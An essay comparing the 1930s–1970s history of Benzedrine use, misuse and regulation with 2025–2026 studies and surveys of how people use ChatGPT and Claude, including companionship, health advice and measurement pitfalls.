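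In 1936, student volunteers at the University of Minnesota discovered that Benzedrine would keep them awake to study. *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?* (Schleim and Quednow, 2018) quotes a 1937 editorial in the AMA's journal, which reported that news of the effects had spread through the student body "by word of mouth" and that students were buying the drug in drug stores to hold off sleep and fatigue before examinations. A year later the journal ran another editorial, headed as a warning, which described the news spreading from campus to campus.

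The press soon picked up the story. Time's *Medicine* column reported overdoses at the universities of Minnesota, Wisconsin and Chicago, where students called the tablets "pepper-up" and "pep pills". It added that students elsewhere who fainted, collapsed or could not sleep while cramming were suspected of using the drug. These suspicions are weak evidence, because students who are cramming sometimes collapse without taking any drug. The *New York Times* was more enthusiastic, calling Benzedrine a "high octane brain fuel", according to Mind Hacks' *The labels change the game remains the same* (2012).

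Mind Hacks says student use boomed after these articles, and reports that the AMA's journal condemned the press coverage. The newspapers did not start the practice, since Time was reporting on students who were already taking the tablets, and the journal's editorial traced the Minnesota use to gossip. But they may well have spread the idea to campuses where students had not heard of it.

SKF hurried to limit the bad publicity because in the spring of 1937 it still lacked the Council's acceptance, and a drug famous for getting students through finals looked less like a medicine. Its decision not to market the tablets for studying made little difference. A wartime item about German pep pills in Time's *Medicine* column still described Benzedrine as a drug that American students often used for cramming.

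SKF never named studying as a use, but according to Distillations, its earliest journal advertisements promised "a sense of increased energy, mental alertness, and capacity for work", and a reader could easily have guessed that students would want such a drug. The advertisements did not start the student use, though, because they appeared only after the Council's decision in December 1937. By then students had already learned about the drug from one another and could buy it without accepting the company's view of what it was for.

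It is less clear that the drug helped them learn. Mind Hacks mentions promising results from the mid-1930s, when researchers tested whether Benzedrine raised intelligence scores in British adults and American children. *The Effect of 10 Mg. of Benzedrine Sulfate on the Otis Test* describes a better-designed experiment. Researchers split 42 male college students into two groups, gave one group 10 milligrams of the drug and the other a placebo, and then tested both groups' mental ability. A week later the groups swapped pills and took another version of the test. The drug did not raise their scores, but having taken the test before raised them slightly.

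Because of that small practice effect, a study that tested people first without the drug and then with it would find higher scores the second time even if the drug did nothing. Swapping the groups let these researchers separate the effect of practice from that of the drug.

The experiment tested a single dose on an ordinary day, so it does not show what the drug does at three in the morning before a final. According to a wartime military bulletin reproduced in Lone Sentry's *WWII Tactical and Technical Trends*, Benzedrine reduced the feeling of tiredness and made sleep difficult, but it did not make a rested man more efficient. The students were probably right that it would keep them awake to study, but probably wrong if they thought it made them cleverer.

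### Bradley's children

Charles Bradley, who ran a psychiatric hospital for children in Rhode Island, was trying to cure headaches. The staff examined some patients by draining fluid from around the brain, replacing it with air and taking X-rays, which left the children with severe headaches. According to Dodd and colleagues, Bradley hoped Benzedrine would stimulate the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes the fluid, to replace what the children had lost.

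Benzedrine did nothing for the headaches. But 14 of the 30 children behaved better and did better at school, according to Bradley, their teachers and the children themselves. Some of the children called the tablets "arithmetic pills". Bradley published the results in 1937. *The Therapeutic Potential of Amphetamine-like Psychostimulants* gives the length of treatment as one week.

The teachers' reports make this stronger evidence than most of what psychiatrists had collected from adults. A child on amphetamine may feel wonderful and believe the schoolwork is going well, but a teacher who hasn't taken the drug can check the arithmetic. But a teacher who knew about the treatment might have hoped for an improvement. One week is also too short to show whether the benefit would last or what the drug might do to a growing child.

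The children were also an unusual group. Salehpour and Gonzalez-Lima report in *Historical development of ADHD from 1753 to 2026* (2026) that Bradley recorded the brain waves of 20 of them and found definite abnormalities in 11. Eight of those 11 had a pattern common in petit mal epilepsy, a form that causes brief lapses of awareness, and Benzedrine seemed to calm seven of the eight. Bradley concluded that parts of these children's brains that normally restrain behaviour were underactive, and that the stimulant had made them more active. This was a reasonable explanation of how a stimulant could make a child quieter. But with so many abnormal recordings, he could not have known whether an ordinary restless schoolchild would respond the same way.

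Bradley was looking at behaviour and schoolwork and thought the drug improved self-control, but other child psychiatrists, who were interested in children's fears and fantasies, thought it relieved anxiety. *The Use of Amphetamine Sulfate (Benzedrine) in Child Psychiatry* describes it as a help in treating neurotic children because it gave them a feeling of well-being and let them feel "secure and loved". In that state, a child could face difficulties and express aggression with less fear. The benefit was temporary, and the psychiatrists insisted on combining the drug with personal therapy.

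### Why better studies were needed

Doctors found Benzedrine hardest to judge when the main result was how a patient felt. Amphetamine makes many people feel energetic and pleased with themselves, so they are likely to report better mood, less fatigue and even greater ability to work, whether or not their illness has changed. A placebo shows how much of the improvement comes from expectation or the passage of time, but it does not solve the problem completely, because patients who have insomnia and a dry mouth can often guess which pill they got.

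Longer studies would also have helped. Solomon, Mitchell and Prinzmetal followed some patients for more than a year, but Bradley treated his for only a week, which is too short to show what happens once the body gets used to a drug. This was a serious gap for depression, because patients might take the tablets for months and the first few days were likely to be the most pleasant.

### Which uses lasted

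Narcolepsy has the simplest later history. Doctors have used amphetamine for it since SKF first sold the tablets, and Dodd and colleagues list several amphetamine products that still have FDA approval for it. Patients can now also take newer drugs, such as modafinil, which has a lower risk of abuse.

Bradley's finding took longer to lead to a standard treatment, partly because the diagnosis did not exist yet. American psychiatry's official manual first included a "hyperkinetic reaction of childhood" in 1968, and its editors adopted the name attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1987. Stimulants are now the usual first drug treatment, and Dodd and colleagues report that about 70 to 80 percent of children with the diagnosis respond well. However, Schleim and Quednow cite a systematic review of amphetamine for ADHD, which found that most of the trials were at high risk of bias and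 too short to reveal much about long-term side effects.

The use of Benzedrine for Parkinson's disease declined, probably not only because of the quality of the 1937 study. The patients who had responded best were survivors of an epidemic that ended in the late 1920s, so doctors saw fewer of them every year.

Amphetamine's effect on depression is harder to judge. It lost its place as a general antidepressant partly because newer drugs arrived and partly because doctors grew worried about dependence and psychosis, so its decline doesn't show that it failed to lift people's mood. Stimulants still have a small role as an addition to other treatment. Dodd and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis that pooled 13 randomized trials with 2,478 participants. Patients who added a stimulant to their treatment had slightly milder symptoms than those who added a placebo, by about a fifth of a standard deviation,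 but the stimulants did not significantly increase the number of patients whose depression went away. Those trials included other stimulants and patients whom antidepressants had failed to help, so they do not directly test Myerson's claim about mild depression. They do suggest that stimulants have a real but modest effect on mood.

Neither SKF's plans nor accidental discovery was a reliable guide to which uses would prove sound. Mild depression was the use SKF had studied, defined and advertised, while the company did little with the use Bradley found by accident. The Minnesota students also discovered their use by accident, and Schleim and Quednow still find little good evidence that stimulants broadly improve healthy people's thinking.

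## What surveys and case reports show about misuse and attempts to stop it

The Minnesota students took Benzedrine for a purpose SKF had not advertised, but they swallowed the tablets as intended. People who misused the inhaler had to break open a device meant for sniffing. Over about thirty years, SKF, a city council and the federal government tried to stop one or both kinds of misuse, starting with directions and foul-tasting additives and ending with caps on amphetamine production.

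### A military prison in 1945

The best-known count of inhaler misuse comes from an American military prison, where the psychiatrists Russell Monroe and Hyman Drell surveyed prisoners in 1945. They published the results in the AMA's journal in 1947 as *Oral use of stimulants obtained from inhalers*. About a quarter of the prisoners had been eating the contents of inhalers. Each inhaler held 250 milligrams of amphetamine, compared with 5 to 10 milligrams in a tablet.

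It would be a mistake to assume that the share was as high as a quarter in the country as a whole. Prisoners are bored and cannot easily get a drink, and an inhaler is small and looks like a cold remedy. According to McGill Office for Science and Society's *Sniffing Benzedrine Inhalers*, guards at military prisons sometimes smuggled inhalers in and sold them at a large profit, and one guard at an Indiana prison had more than three hundred in his room. The prisoners had also come from armed forces that issued Benzedrine for fatigue, so some already knew how it felt. The survey therefore cannot show how common the habit was among civilians, or whether the men kept it up after their release. It also relied on prisoners to admit to something that could get them into trouble.

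An encyclopedia article, *Amphetamine Epidemics*, suggests that inhalers may have introduced hundreds of thousands of Americans to amphetamine misuse, but the practice was most common in prisons. If so, Monroe and Drell studied inhaler misuse in the setting where it was most common.

### Hot pepper and black dye

SKF's first limit on the inhaler's use was its directions, which told people to sniff it. Jazz musicians were ignoring the directions by the 1930s, and the McGill Office for Science and Society reports that the saxophonist Charlie Parker was known for cracking open an inhaler before he played. The directions did not stop people who wanted a stimulant. They may have kept some buyers from thinking of the inhaler as a stimulant, but nobody measured that.

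Under rules that followed the 1938 drug law, the FDA had already classed amphetamine among the drugs that no label could make safe for people to take on their own, so tablet buyers needed a prescription. Customers could still buy a whole inhaler without one, presumably because a person who used it properly inhaled so little.

SKF began to worry when it learned that drug users in British Columbia were mixing the contents of inhalers with morphine and injecting them. It feared that Canada would class amphetamine as a narcotic and require a prescription for the inhaler, which would have greatly reduced sales. In 1943 it turned to capsaicin, which makes peppers hot, and a black dye that would stain the user's mouth. These were early abuse deterrents, physical changes to a drug product meant to make misuse unpleasant or difficult. California wanted more, so SKF promised to add the dye there along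 with picric acid, which tasted awful and caused nausea.

The additives persuaded legislators not to restrict the inhaler, but their effect on users is unclear. Monroe and Drell did their survey two years after SKF started adding pepper, so if the prison's inhalers contained it, a quarter of the men were using them despite the taste. But SKF made these changes to satisfy particular governments and may not have sold the same inhaler everywhere, so the survey is a poor test of whether the additives deterred misuse.

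### Taking the amphetamine out

By 1949 SKF had replaced the amphetamine with propylhexedrine, a related decongestant, and renamed the inhaler Benzedrex. People had much less reason to break the new inhaler open. *Abuse, Toxicology and the Resurgence of Propylhexedrine* (Teja, Dodge and Stanciu, 2020) cites an estimate that propylhexedrine has one-twelfth of amphetamine's stimulant effect on the brain.

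Time reported in 1959 that the problem then died down until about 1954, when the Pfeiffer Company of St. Louis brought out Valo, an inhaler with 200 milligrams of amphetamine. Misuse soon returned. This is close to a natural experiment, since misuse faded when a popular inhaler lost its amphetamine and returned when another inhaler supplied it. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had counted users before and after. Distillations notes that other companies had been selling inhalers with similar stimulants, such as methamphetamine, so SKF's change did not remove every alternative.

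Valo caused the most trouble in Kansas City. Eight high-school students had driven to a football game in Oklahoma City, where local teenagers showed them how to inject the drug, and they brought the practice home. By 1959 police were questioning at least ten users a week. They knew of at least 200 in the city and guessed that there were at least 400 more. Sales of Valo, which cost 75 cents, were about 1,000 a week above normal. That would be fewer than two extra inhalers a week for each of 600 users, so the police guess was plausible. Virtually all the users they questioned admitted to robberies or muggings, but users brought in for questioning are hardly typical of users in general.

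Pfeiffer had added a bitter, nauseating chemical to Valo. According to *Time*, this was why users had stopped chewing the filler or drinking beer they had soaked it in, and were injecting the drug instead. If *Time* was right, the deterrent moved some users to a more dangerous method, since an injection delivers the drug all at once and can cause infections. But users in British Columbia had been injecting amphetamine before SKF added anything to its inhalers, so the bitter taste was not the only reason people injected the drug.

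The city council banned the sale of the inhalers without a prescription, but the ban proved unenforceable. Kansas City sits on a state line and has suburbs on both sides, so buyers probably had to drive only a few miles to buy the inhalers elsewhere. Senator Thomas Hennings of Missouri then introduced a bill for a national prescription rule, and the FDA decided that it could issue one under its existing powers. The rule made the inhalers prescription drugs but left them legal, although *Distillations* says the FDA banned them in 1959. Pfeiffer decided to take the amphetamine out of Valo anyway. Any drop in misuse after that could have come from the federal rule, Pfeiffer's decision or both.

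The 1959 rule covered amphetamine but not every drug with similar effects. Some people switched to methamphetamine inhalers, using the drug "as a substitute for amphetamine tablets", according to a later federal rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Amphetamine and methamphetamine inhalers regarded as prescription drugs*. That rule put methamphetamine inhalers on prescription too. Another inhaler, Wyamine, contained the stimulant mephentermine. *Mephentermine Psychosis* describes three patients who became paranoid, some with hallucinations, while misusing it, and calls its continued sale a "loophole" in the rules on stimulants. According to *Amphetamine Epidemics*, amphetamine-like drugs remained in over-the-counter inhalers until 1971.

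Misuse continued with Benzedrex. Teja and colleagues treated a 25-year-old man who had become agitated and attacked relatives after swallowing the contents of propylhexedrine inhalers. A court had ordered him into treatment for stimulant use, and he had read that ordinary drug tests would not detect propylhexedrine. They also cite 15 deaths among people who injected the drug. More recently, the FDA suggested that manufacturers redesign the inhalers and make them smaller, according to HBW Insight's *Propylhexedrine Abuse Prompts US FDA To Suggest OTC Nasal Inhaler Modifications*.

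Still, propylhexedrine has mostly attracted people who cannot get something better, and Teja and colleagues describe its reputation as a stimulant of last resort. An American study in 1988 found no sign that its misuse was growing. No national survey tracks propylhexedrine, so the comparison with Benzedrine is rough, but replacing the drug looks considerably more effective than making it taste bad.

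### The pills from the doctor

The inhalers got a good deal of attention from police and newspapers, but *Distillations* says that they appealed to only a minority of recreational users. The tablets were nearly as easy to get and came in measured doses. SKF also kept advertising them for new groups of patients. After the war it promoted amphetamine for depression after childbirth and depression from chronic pain. In one advertisement for Dexedrine, its brand of the right-handed form, it blamed modern life, including atomic devastation and "too much government". Once SKF's patent expired, competitors could legally sell amphetamine too. The FDA approved nearly 30 applications for amphetamine and related products in the following decade, many of them for mixtures.

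In 1962 the FDA estimated that American companies were making eight billion amphetamine pills a year, more than ten times Rasmussen's figure for 1945. That was about 43 pills per person in the country. At 10 milligrams each, the pills would have contained as much amphetamine as more than 200 million Benzedrine inhalers.

The estimate may be too high. King, in *The Drug Hang Up, America's Fifty-Year Folly*, says that the FDA periodically released alarming figures of this kind, and that production numbers from the period were easy to inflate. The FDA was seeking stronger powers over these drugs, so it had a reason to prefer a high figure. It also claimed that at least half the pills went to the illicit market, which is even harder to check because illegal sales aren't reliably recorded. But even half the official total would have far exceeded the amount people were getting from inhalers.

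Rasmussen estimated that nearly seven million Americans, or one adult in twenty, used amphetamine by prescription in 1970, and that illicit users brought the total to about ten million, according to The New Atlantis' *The Downer About Uppers*. So roughly seven in ten users had a prescription. If those ten million had shared eight billion pills equally, each would have taken more than two a day all year. Many patients took the drug for only a few weeks, so either production was lower than the FDA thought or a smaller group was taking a great many pills.

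We can't divide the harm by source as neatly as we can the users, because no one counted overdoses, psychoses and addictions according to whether the drug came from a doctor, a dealer or a broken inhaler. A person who swallowed 250 milligrams at once ran a much bigger immediate risk than someone taking one tablet each morning. But with millions of people on prescriptions, even a low rate of serious trouble would produce more cases than a high rate among inhaler users. Rasmussen calls the American epidemic mainly iatrogenic, or caused by medical treatment. The label "illicit" can also hide a pill's medical origin, since a legal factory may have made it and a doctor may have prescribed it before someone sold it on.

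### Psychosis and dependence

As early as 1938, Young and Scoville reported paranoid psychosis in people taking Benzedrine for narcolepsy, the use for which the drug had the best evidence. Their illness came from a treatment that the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry had accepted a few months earlier, not from misuse.

Doctors published little more about it over the next twenty years. Burton Angrist, a psychiatrist who later interviewed such patients at Bellevue Hospital in New York, counted about 20 reports describing some 30 cases between 1938 and 1958. Then a monograph by the British psychiatrist P. H. Connell described 42. Angrist's *Studies of amphetamine psychosis* summarizes Connell's findings. Patients typically believed others were persecuting them, thought ordinary events were aimed at them, and heard or saw things that were not there. Unlike many people with a high fever, they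 were fully conscious and did not seem confused. Connell concluded that the condition was much more common in Britain than the published reports suggested.

That was a reasonable conclusion, since one doctor had found more cases than all the earlier authors together. A patient like this would have looked very much like someone with schizophrenia, and a doctor who didn't ask about pills could easily have misdiagnosed them. Connell seems to have seen the problem, since the second part of his book dealt with chemical tests for the drug, according to a review in the *British Medical Journal*, *Amphetamine Psychosis* (1959). But Connell had collected cases of people who had become ill, so the monograph could not show what share of users did.

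The case evidence also could not fully rule out that amphetamine had only brought out an existing illness, or that the patients were suffering from lack of sleep. Researchers tested these explanations in the early 1970s by giving volunteers very high doses of amphetamine. Some developed the same paranoid state and recovered within days of stopping. This could happen in people with no history of schizophrenia, and lack of sleep did not explain it.

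Dependence was more variable. Brecher writes that some people with narcolepsy, and some who took the drug now and then for tiredness, did well on the same small dose for years. Others went from one or two tablets to handfuls, and often became psychotic. A family doctor could easily think the drug was safe, since the patients who stayed on a small dose kept coming back and said they felt fine. According to the FDA, people noticed the drug's habit-forming effects early, and amphetamines and barbiturates together probably took up more of the agency's enforcement time from the 1940s to the 1960s than all other drugs combined.

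### Records, schedules and quotas

Truck drivers were taking amphetamine to stay awake on long hauls, so FDA inspectors dressed as drivers and went undercover. Brecher thinks the periodic crackdowns did little good and may have done harm, because the publicity advertised the drug while the risk of arrest raised its price and drew in new sellers.

In 1965 the federal government required drug companies to keep better records so that inspectors could trace missing pills. Brecher says this made it harder to divert legally made pills to the black market, but also greatly encouraged people to make amphetamine illegally in kitchens and garages. *Distillations* calls the rule "virtually unenforceable" and says doctors who went along with their patients' habits had little to lose. The two accounts are compatible, because records can show that pills went missing between the factory and the pharmacy,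 but pills prescribed by a willing doctor have valid paperwork.

The government went further in 1971, when it moved amphetamine to Schedule II, the strictest legal category for drugs with an accepted medical use. *Prescription Drug Control Under the Federal Controlled Substances Act* explains that officials set annual quotas on how much of a Schedule II drug companies may make, and that the law also defines when doctors may prescribe it. The quotas were the first of the American limits to cap total production. After reviewing 200 trials with 10,000 patients in the 1970s, the FDA accepted that amphetamines helped with obesity but restricted the labelled use to short periods.

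Even so, Schedule II did not immediately stop careless prescribing. In 1972 amphetamine use rose sharply among heroin addicts in Washington, D.C., and six doctors there wrote 12,602 amphetamine prescriptions in a few months. In September the police, treatment agencies and the local medical society agreed on a plan. Manufacturers cut shipments to the city, new guidelines told doctors to prescribe amphetamine only for narcolepsy and hyperactive children, and one heavy prescriber received a harsh sentence. Over the next three months the share of urine samples that tested positive fell from 36.3 to 17 percent at a treatment centre and from 17.6 to 5 percent among people in court cases. The street price of a tablet more than doubled.

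*Effects of legal restraint on the use of drugs* (Smart, 1976) reviews the evidence on whether legal limits reduce drug use. Its clearest case is from Britain, where the British Medical Association, the Ministry of Health and the main manufacturers agreed in 1968 to stop supplying injectable methamphetamine to ordinary pharmacies and supply only hospitals. A researcher was already following 800 drug users in an area south of London. About 40 of them regularly injected methamphetamine before July 1968, but only two did by 1969. There was no big education campaign or change in treatment at the same time, so the withdrawal is the most likely explanation. However, these users took many drugs, and most of them probably kept taking the others.

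Sweden's experience is harder to interpret. From 1965, about ten doctors prescribed stimulants freely to more than 200 people, most of whom injected them, and some of the drugs reached other users. New cases of injecting fell after the government ended the practice in 1967. But the government also raised penalties and greatly expanded the drug police, so any of the three changes could have caused the fall. Smart found no controlled study of any legal limit.

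*Evaluating Drug Control Effectiveness* (Gropper, 1975) compared how often hospitals, crisis centres and medical examiners reported nine drugs in the months before and after the government tightened control over them in 1973. The Drug Enforcement Administration, where Gropper worked, noted that nobody had yet verified whether putting a drug on a schedule generally reduced its abuse. Reports fell for all nine drugs. For five previously unscheduled diet drugs, they fell by 15 to 68 percent, compared with 2 percent for other drugs over the same period. For three barbiturates moved up to Schedule II, they fell by 14 to 30 percent, compared with 9 percent.

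Amphetamine was not one of the nine. Its 1971 rescheduling most resembles that of the barbiturates, because both were already on a lower schedule, so the study suggests that it had a modest benefit. However, the study covered periods of only eight to ten months, and an enforcement agency was evaluating its own work. The study does have a comparison group, which most of Smart's studies lacked.

Later events make it hard to credit the 1971 rules with a permanent fall in amphetamine use. *The New Atlantis* notes that cocaine replaced amphetamine among fashionable users, who might have switched without any quota. Illegal production picked up again after a brief lull. By 2005, according to Rasmussen, combined medical use of Adderall, a modern amphetamine, and Ritalin, a related stimulant, had reached about the level of medical amphetamine use in 1969. Officials set the production quota and can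 raise it when doctors prescribe more.

### Which limits made a difference

Some of the American measures changed the wording, while others changed the product, people's access to it or the total supply. The evidence for each is uneven.

| Limit | What it changed | Evidence that it reduced misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Directions to sniff the inhaler | Wording | None; users were opening inhalers by the 1930s |
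| Pepper, dye and picric acid, from 1943 | Product | Weak; a similar additive in Valo may have encouraged injecting |
| Propylhexedrine in place of amphetamine, 1949 | Product | Fairly good, but without counts of users |
| Kansas City prescription rule | Access | None; the city could not enforce it |
| Federal prescription rule for amphetamine inhalers, 1959 | Access | Weak; Pfeiffer dropped amphetamine at about the same time, and some users switched drugs |
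| Record-keeping, from 1965 | Supply, by making diversion easier to trace | Mixed; illegal manufacture grew |
| Schedule II and quotas, from 1971 | Access and supply | Moderate, and mostly from similar measures elsewhere |
| Short-term-only labels for obesity, 1970s | Wording | None that separates the labels from the quotas |

Smart explained the successes by arguing that legal limits work best on drug companies and doctors, who are few, regulated and mostly anxious to behave well. In Britain, a handful of organizations could agree to take a drug off pharmacy shelves. Officials had no such control over the people making amphetamine in kitchens and garages.

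## What usage records and surveys show people do with AI models

In the 1960s the FDA could estimate how many amphetamine pills companies made, but it had little idea what people did with them. AI developers can learn more about use, because every request to a model they host passes through their computers. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, a competing assistant, published several studies based on records of such requests. We can compare the findings with what each company said its product was for.

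### ChatGPT moves away from work

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", a label that meant the product was unfinished but didn't specify a use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examines what people did with it, using one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI.

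By the middle of 2025, practical guidance made up about 29 percent of messages, while writing and seeking information each made up about 24 percent. Practical guidance means advice fitted to the user, such as a training plan for a particular runner. A question with the same answer for everybody counts as seeking information. Over the whole period, tutoring and teaching alone made up about 10 percent of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9 percent, and games and role play 0.4 percent.

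The biggest change was in the share of messages unrelated to paid work, which rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but the others grew eightfold. This resembles Benzedrine in the late 1930s, when the inhaler kept selling while people found new uses for the tablets.

Some of the apparent shift away from work use may be people switching to other products. Technical help fell from 12 to about 5 percent of messages, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had switched to coding tools that their sample did not cover. OpenAI now updates its figures regularly, but according to its *Signals individual data*, they probably understate business and technical use because they leave out company accounts and Codex, its coding agent.

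But new customers do not explain most of the change. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had signed up early also shifted toward non-work use. The researchers think users were slowly discovering new things to do with abilities the models already had. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which follows individual users over time, describes people starting with a few uses and later bringing up more sensitive subjects, such as health and mental health. They may have come to trust the model more, or they may simply have had more time to develop health problems.

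OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried within six months of signing up. The increase is less impressive than it sounds because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, so the number could never fall. Someone who tried image generation once and then went back to fixing emails would permanently count as a broader user. The same data show people sending 50 percent more messages a day, which is better evidence that they were relying on ChatGPT more.

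OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published with the 2025 study, described AI as something people could use to "unlock their potential and shape their own future". This public account of ChatGPT's purpose was broad enough to cover any ordinary use, but nobody could have predicted from it that tutoring would be more than twice as common as programming.

OpenAI's later marketing put more weight on work. In August 2026, its *From asking to doing* said that AI was moving from something people ask to something they put to work. The main evidence was that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside it, but that comparison does not show a change over time. The 2025 study had found the opposite trend, with requests for information and advice growing faster than requests to produce something.

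### Coding, advice and companionship with Claude

Claude's users have been more technical than ChatGPT's. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, coding made up 36 percent of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's site for the public, and 44 percent of the traffic from software that connects to Claude directly. Programming made up only 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues compared their figure with an earlier one from Anthropic and attributed the gap partly to different customers and partly to method, since Anthropic had counted only conversations that might involve a job. Models with similar abilities can evidently be used quite differently.

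Anthropic has been more willing than OpenAI to say what its product is not for. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) starts from the company's position that it did not design Claude for emotional support, but reports how often people used it that way. Axios's *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the report the company's first formal acknowledgment of this use.

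Anthropic used an automated tool to search about 4.5 million conversations for those in which people sought things like coaching, counselling, company or relationship advice. It excluded requests to write stories, and role play in which the user sent fewer than four messages. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9 percent of the total. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5 percent, and romantic or sexual role play less than 0.1 percent.

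Here the company's statement looks like a good prediction, since about 97 percent of conversations were about something else. It is less clear whether the statement kept anyone away. Anthropic credits the low rate of sexual role play to Claude's training, which discourages it. People who want an AI companion can also go to services built for that, where Anthropic says the pattern may be very different.

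In longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, which the person had not come for. By then, they are unlikely to be thinking about a policy they read when signing up. Claude pushed back in fewer than one in ten supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons.

A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked at advice more broadly. It took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6 percent were from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27 percent of these, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent. The new category included questions about medication doses and credit card debt, which the earlier study was not trying to count, so the results do not show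 that emotional use had doubled since 2025.

Health guidance therefore made up about 1.6 percent of all the conversations, or some 10,000 in the sample. Anthropic stated in the same report that it had not designed Claude to provide medical guidance or professional care. Some people told Claude they were asking it because they could not reach or afford a professional. A notice advising these people to see a doctor would not have given them much of an alternative.

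Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside groups used Claude's usage records to study their own questions. Researchers at Stanford University examined about 250,000 conversations from the spring of 2026 and found that over half involved delegating a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. This was most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. In nearly three quarters of conversations, however, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

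### What people tell surveys

Surveys give a very different impression of how common AI companionship is. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent to get advice and 33 percent as a companion.

In most countries, these young people were more likely to rate their relationship with an AI companion as middling than as good or bad. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions called the relationship high quality, compared with 12 percent of the Poles. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

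The use of AI for companionship extends beyond young people. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27 percent of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

Surveys can also measure uses that developers don't count separately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 21 percent said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot in the November 2026 elections. OpenAI's 2025 study sorted messages into 24 categories, none of them for politics. A question about a candidate would probably have gone under "specific info", along with questions about marathon qualifying times.

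NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters asking AI whom to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 10 percent said they had done this or planned to. The question combined past use with plans, so the poll does not show how many people had already done it.

### Why the figures disagree

OpenAI found that 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, while Gallup found that 33 percent of young people had used AI as a companion. Both figures can be right because OpenAI counted messages and Gallup counted people.

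The share of messages about a topic does not show how many people raise it. If a student sends ChatGPT 99 messages about chemistry homework and one about feeling lonely, only 1 percent of the messages are personal, but a survey would count the student as someone who uses ChatGPT for personal matters. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 1.9 percent of those messages were about relationships and personal reflection, that made 342 million a week. They could have come from 342 million people who sent one each, nearly half of all users, or from 10 million people who sent about 34 each.

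The studies also covered different people. OpenAI left out anyone who gave an age under 18, while Gallup included people as young as 15. OpenAI also excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of having their messages used to train models. People may be especially likely to delete a conversation about a breakup or a frightening symptom. Excluding banned accounts is a bigger problem for studying forbidden uses, because it removes some of the people who were caught.

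Automated labelling is another source of error. A second study called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, compared automated labels with human ones. It measured agreement with kappa, a score that is 0 when labels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.82, which is good, for whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal life, but only 0.55 for what the user wanted from the exchange. When the software labelled a user as expressing views or feelings, it was right 35 percent of the time.

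OpenAI's own labels may be more or less accurate than that. But the result suggests that software distinguishes homework from office work more reliably than it identifies users who want to talk, and accurate labels matter most for emotional use.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how the company's own tool can mislead. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one every time. The tool's instructions also favour describing harmful behaviour clearly, so it can label ordinary legal help something like "uncredentialed legal advice". And it puts each conversation in a single group, although roughly 10 percent cover several topics. The Stanford result about consequential tasks also relies on Claude's judgment, so "over half" is best read as "very common" rather than as a precise measurement.

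Surveys have the opposite weakness. People know what they meant when they typed something, but they forget, and some are embarrassed. They also interpret words differently: one teenager might call a chatbot a companion after ten bored minutes with it, while another who talks to one every night might call it only a tool. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a monthly survey of Claude users to supplement its usage records. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) explains that it did so because the records don't show Claude's effects outside a session.

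Outsiders also have few ways to check the companies' counts. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public project that collects and analyses real conversations. Anthropic's pilot partly answers this complaint, because the outside groups chose their questions and could publish results the company disliked. But they never saw the conversations, and Anthropic withheld categories that described how users had got around its safeguards.

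### Turning a small share into a number of people

In October 2025 OpenAI published one estimate that did count people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

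800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI also reported the share of messages, which was only 0.05 percent even though it included less explicit signs. A reader who saw only that figure could easily think the problem was a third of the size.

The result is sensitive to small errors. If the software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million. It could also have missed people who hinted at their plans or wrote about them as fiction. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 1.2 million, though only a very large error would make it small.

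By August 2026, OpenAI said that more than a billion people used ChatGPT. If the rate had stayed the same and all of them used it every week, the count would be at least 1.5 million, but we do not know that either condition holds. The estimate does show that a tiny part of a product's use can involve more people than live in many large cities. It does not show that ChatGPT made anybody suicidal, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are.

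### From health questions to ChatGPT Health

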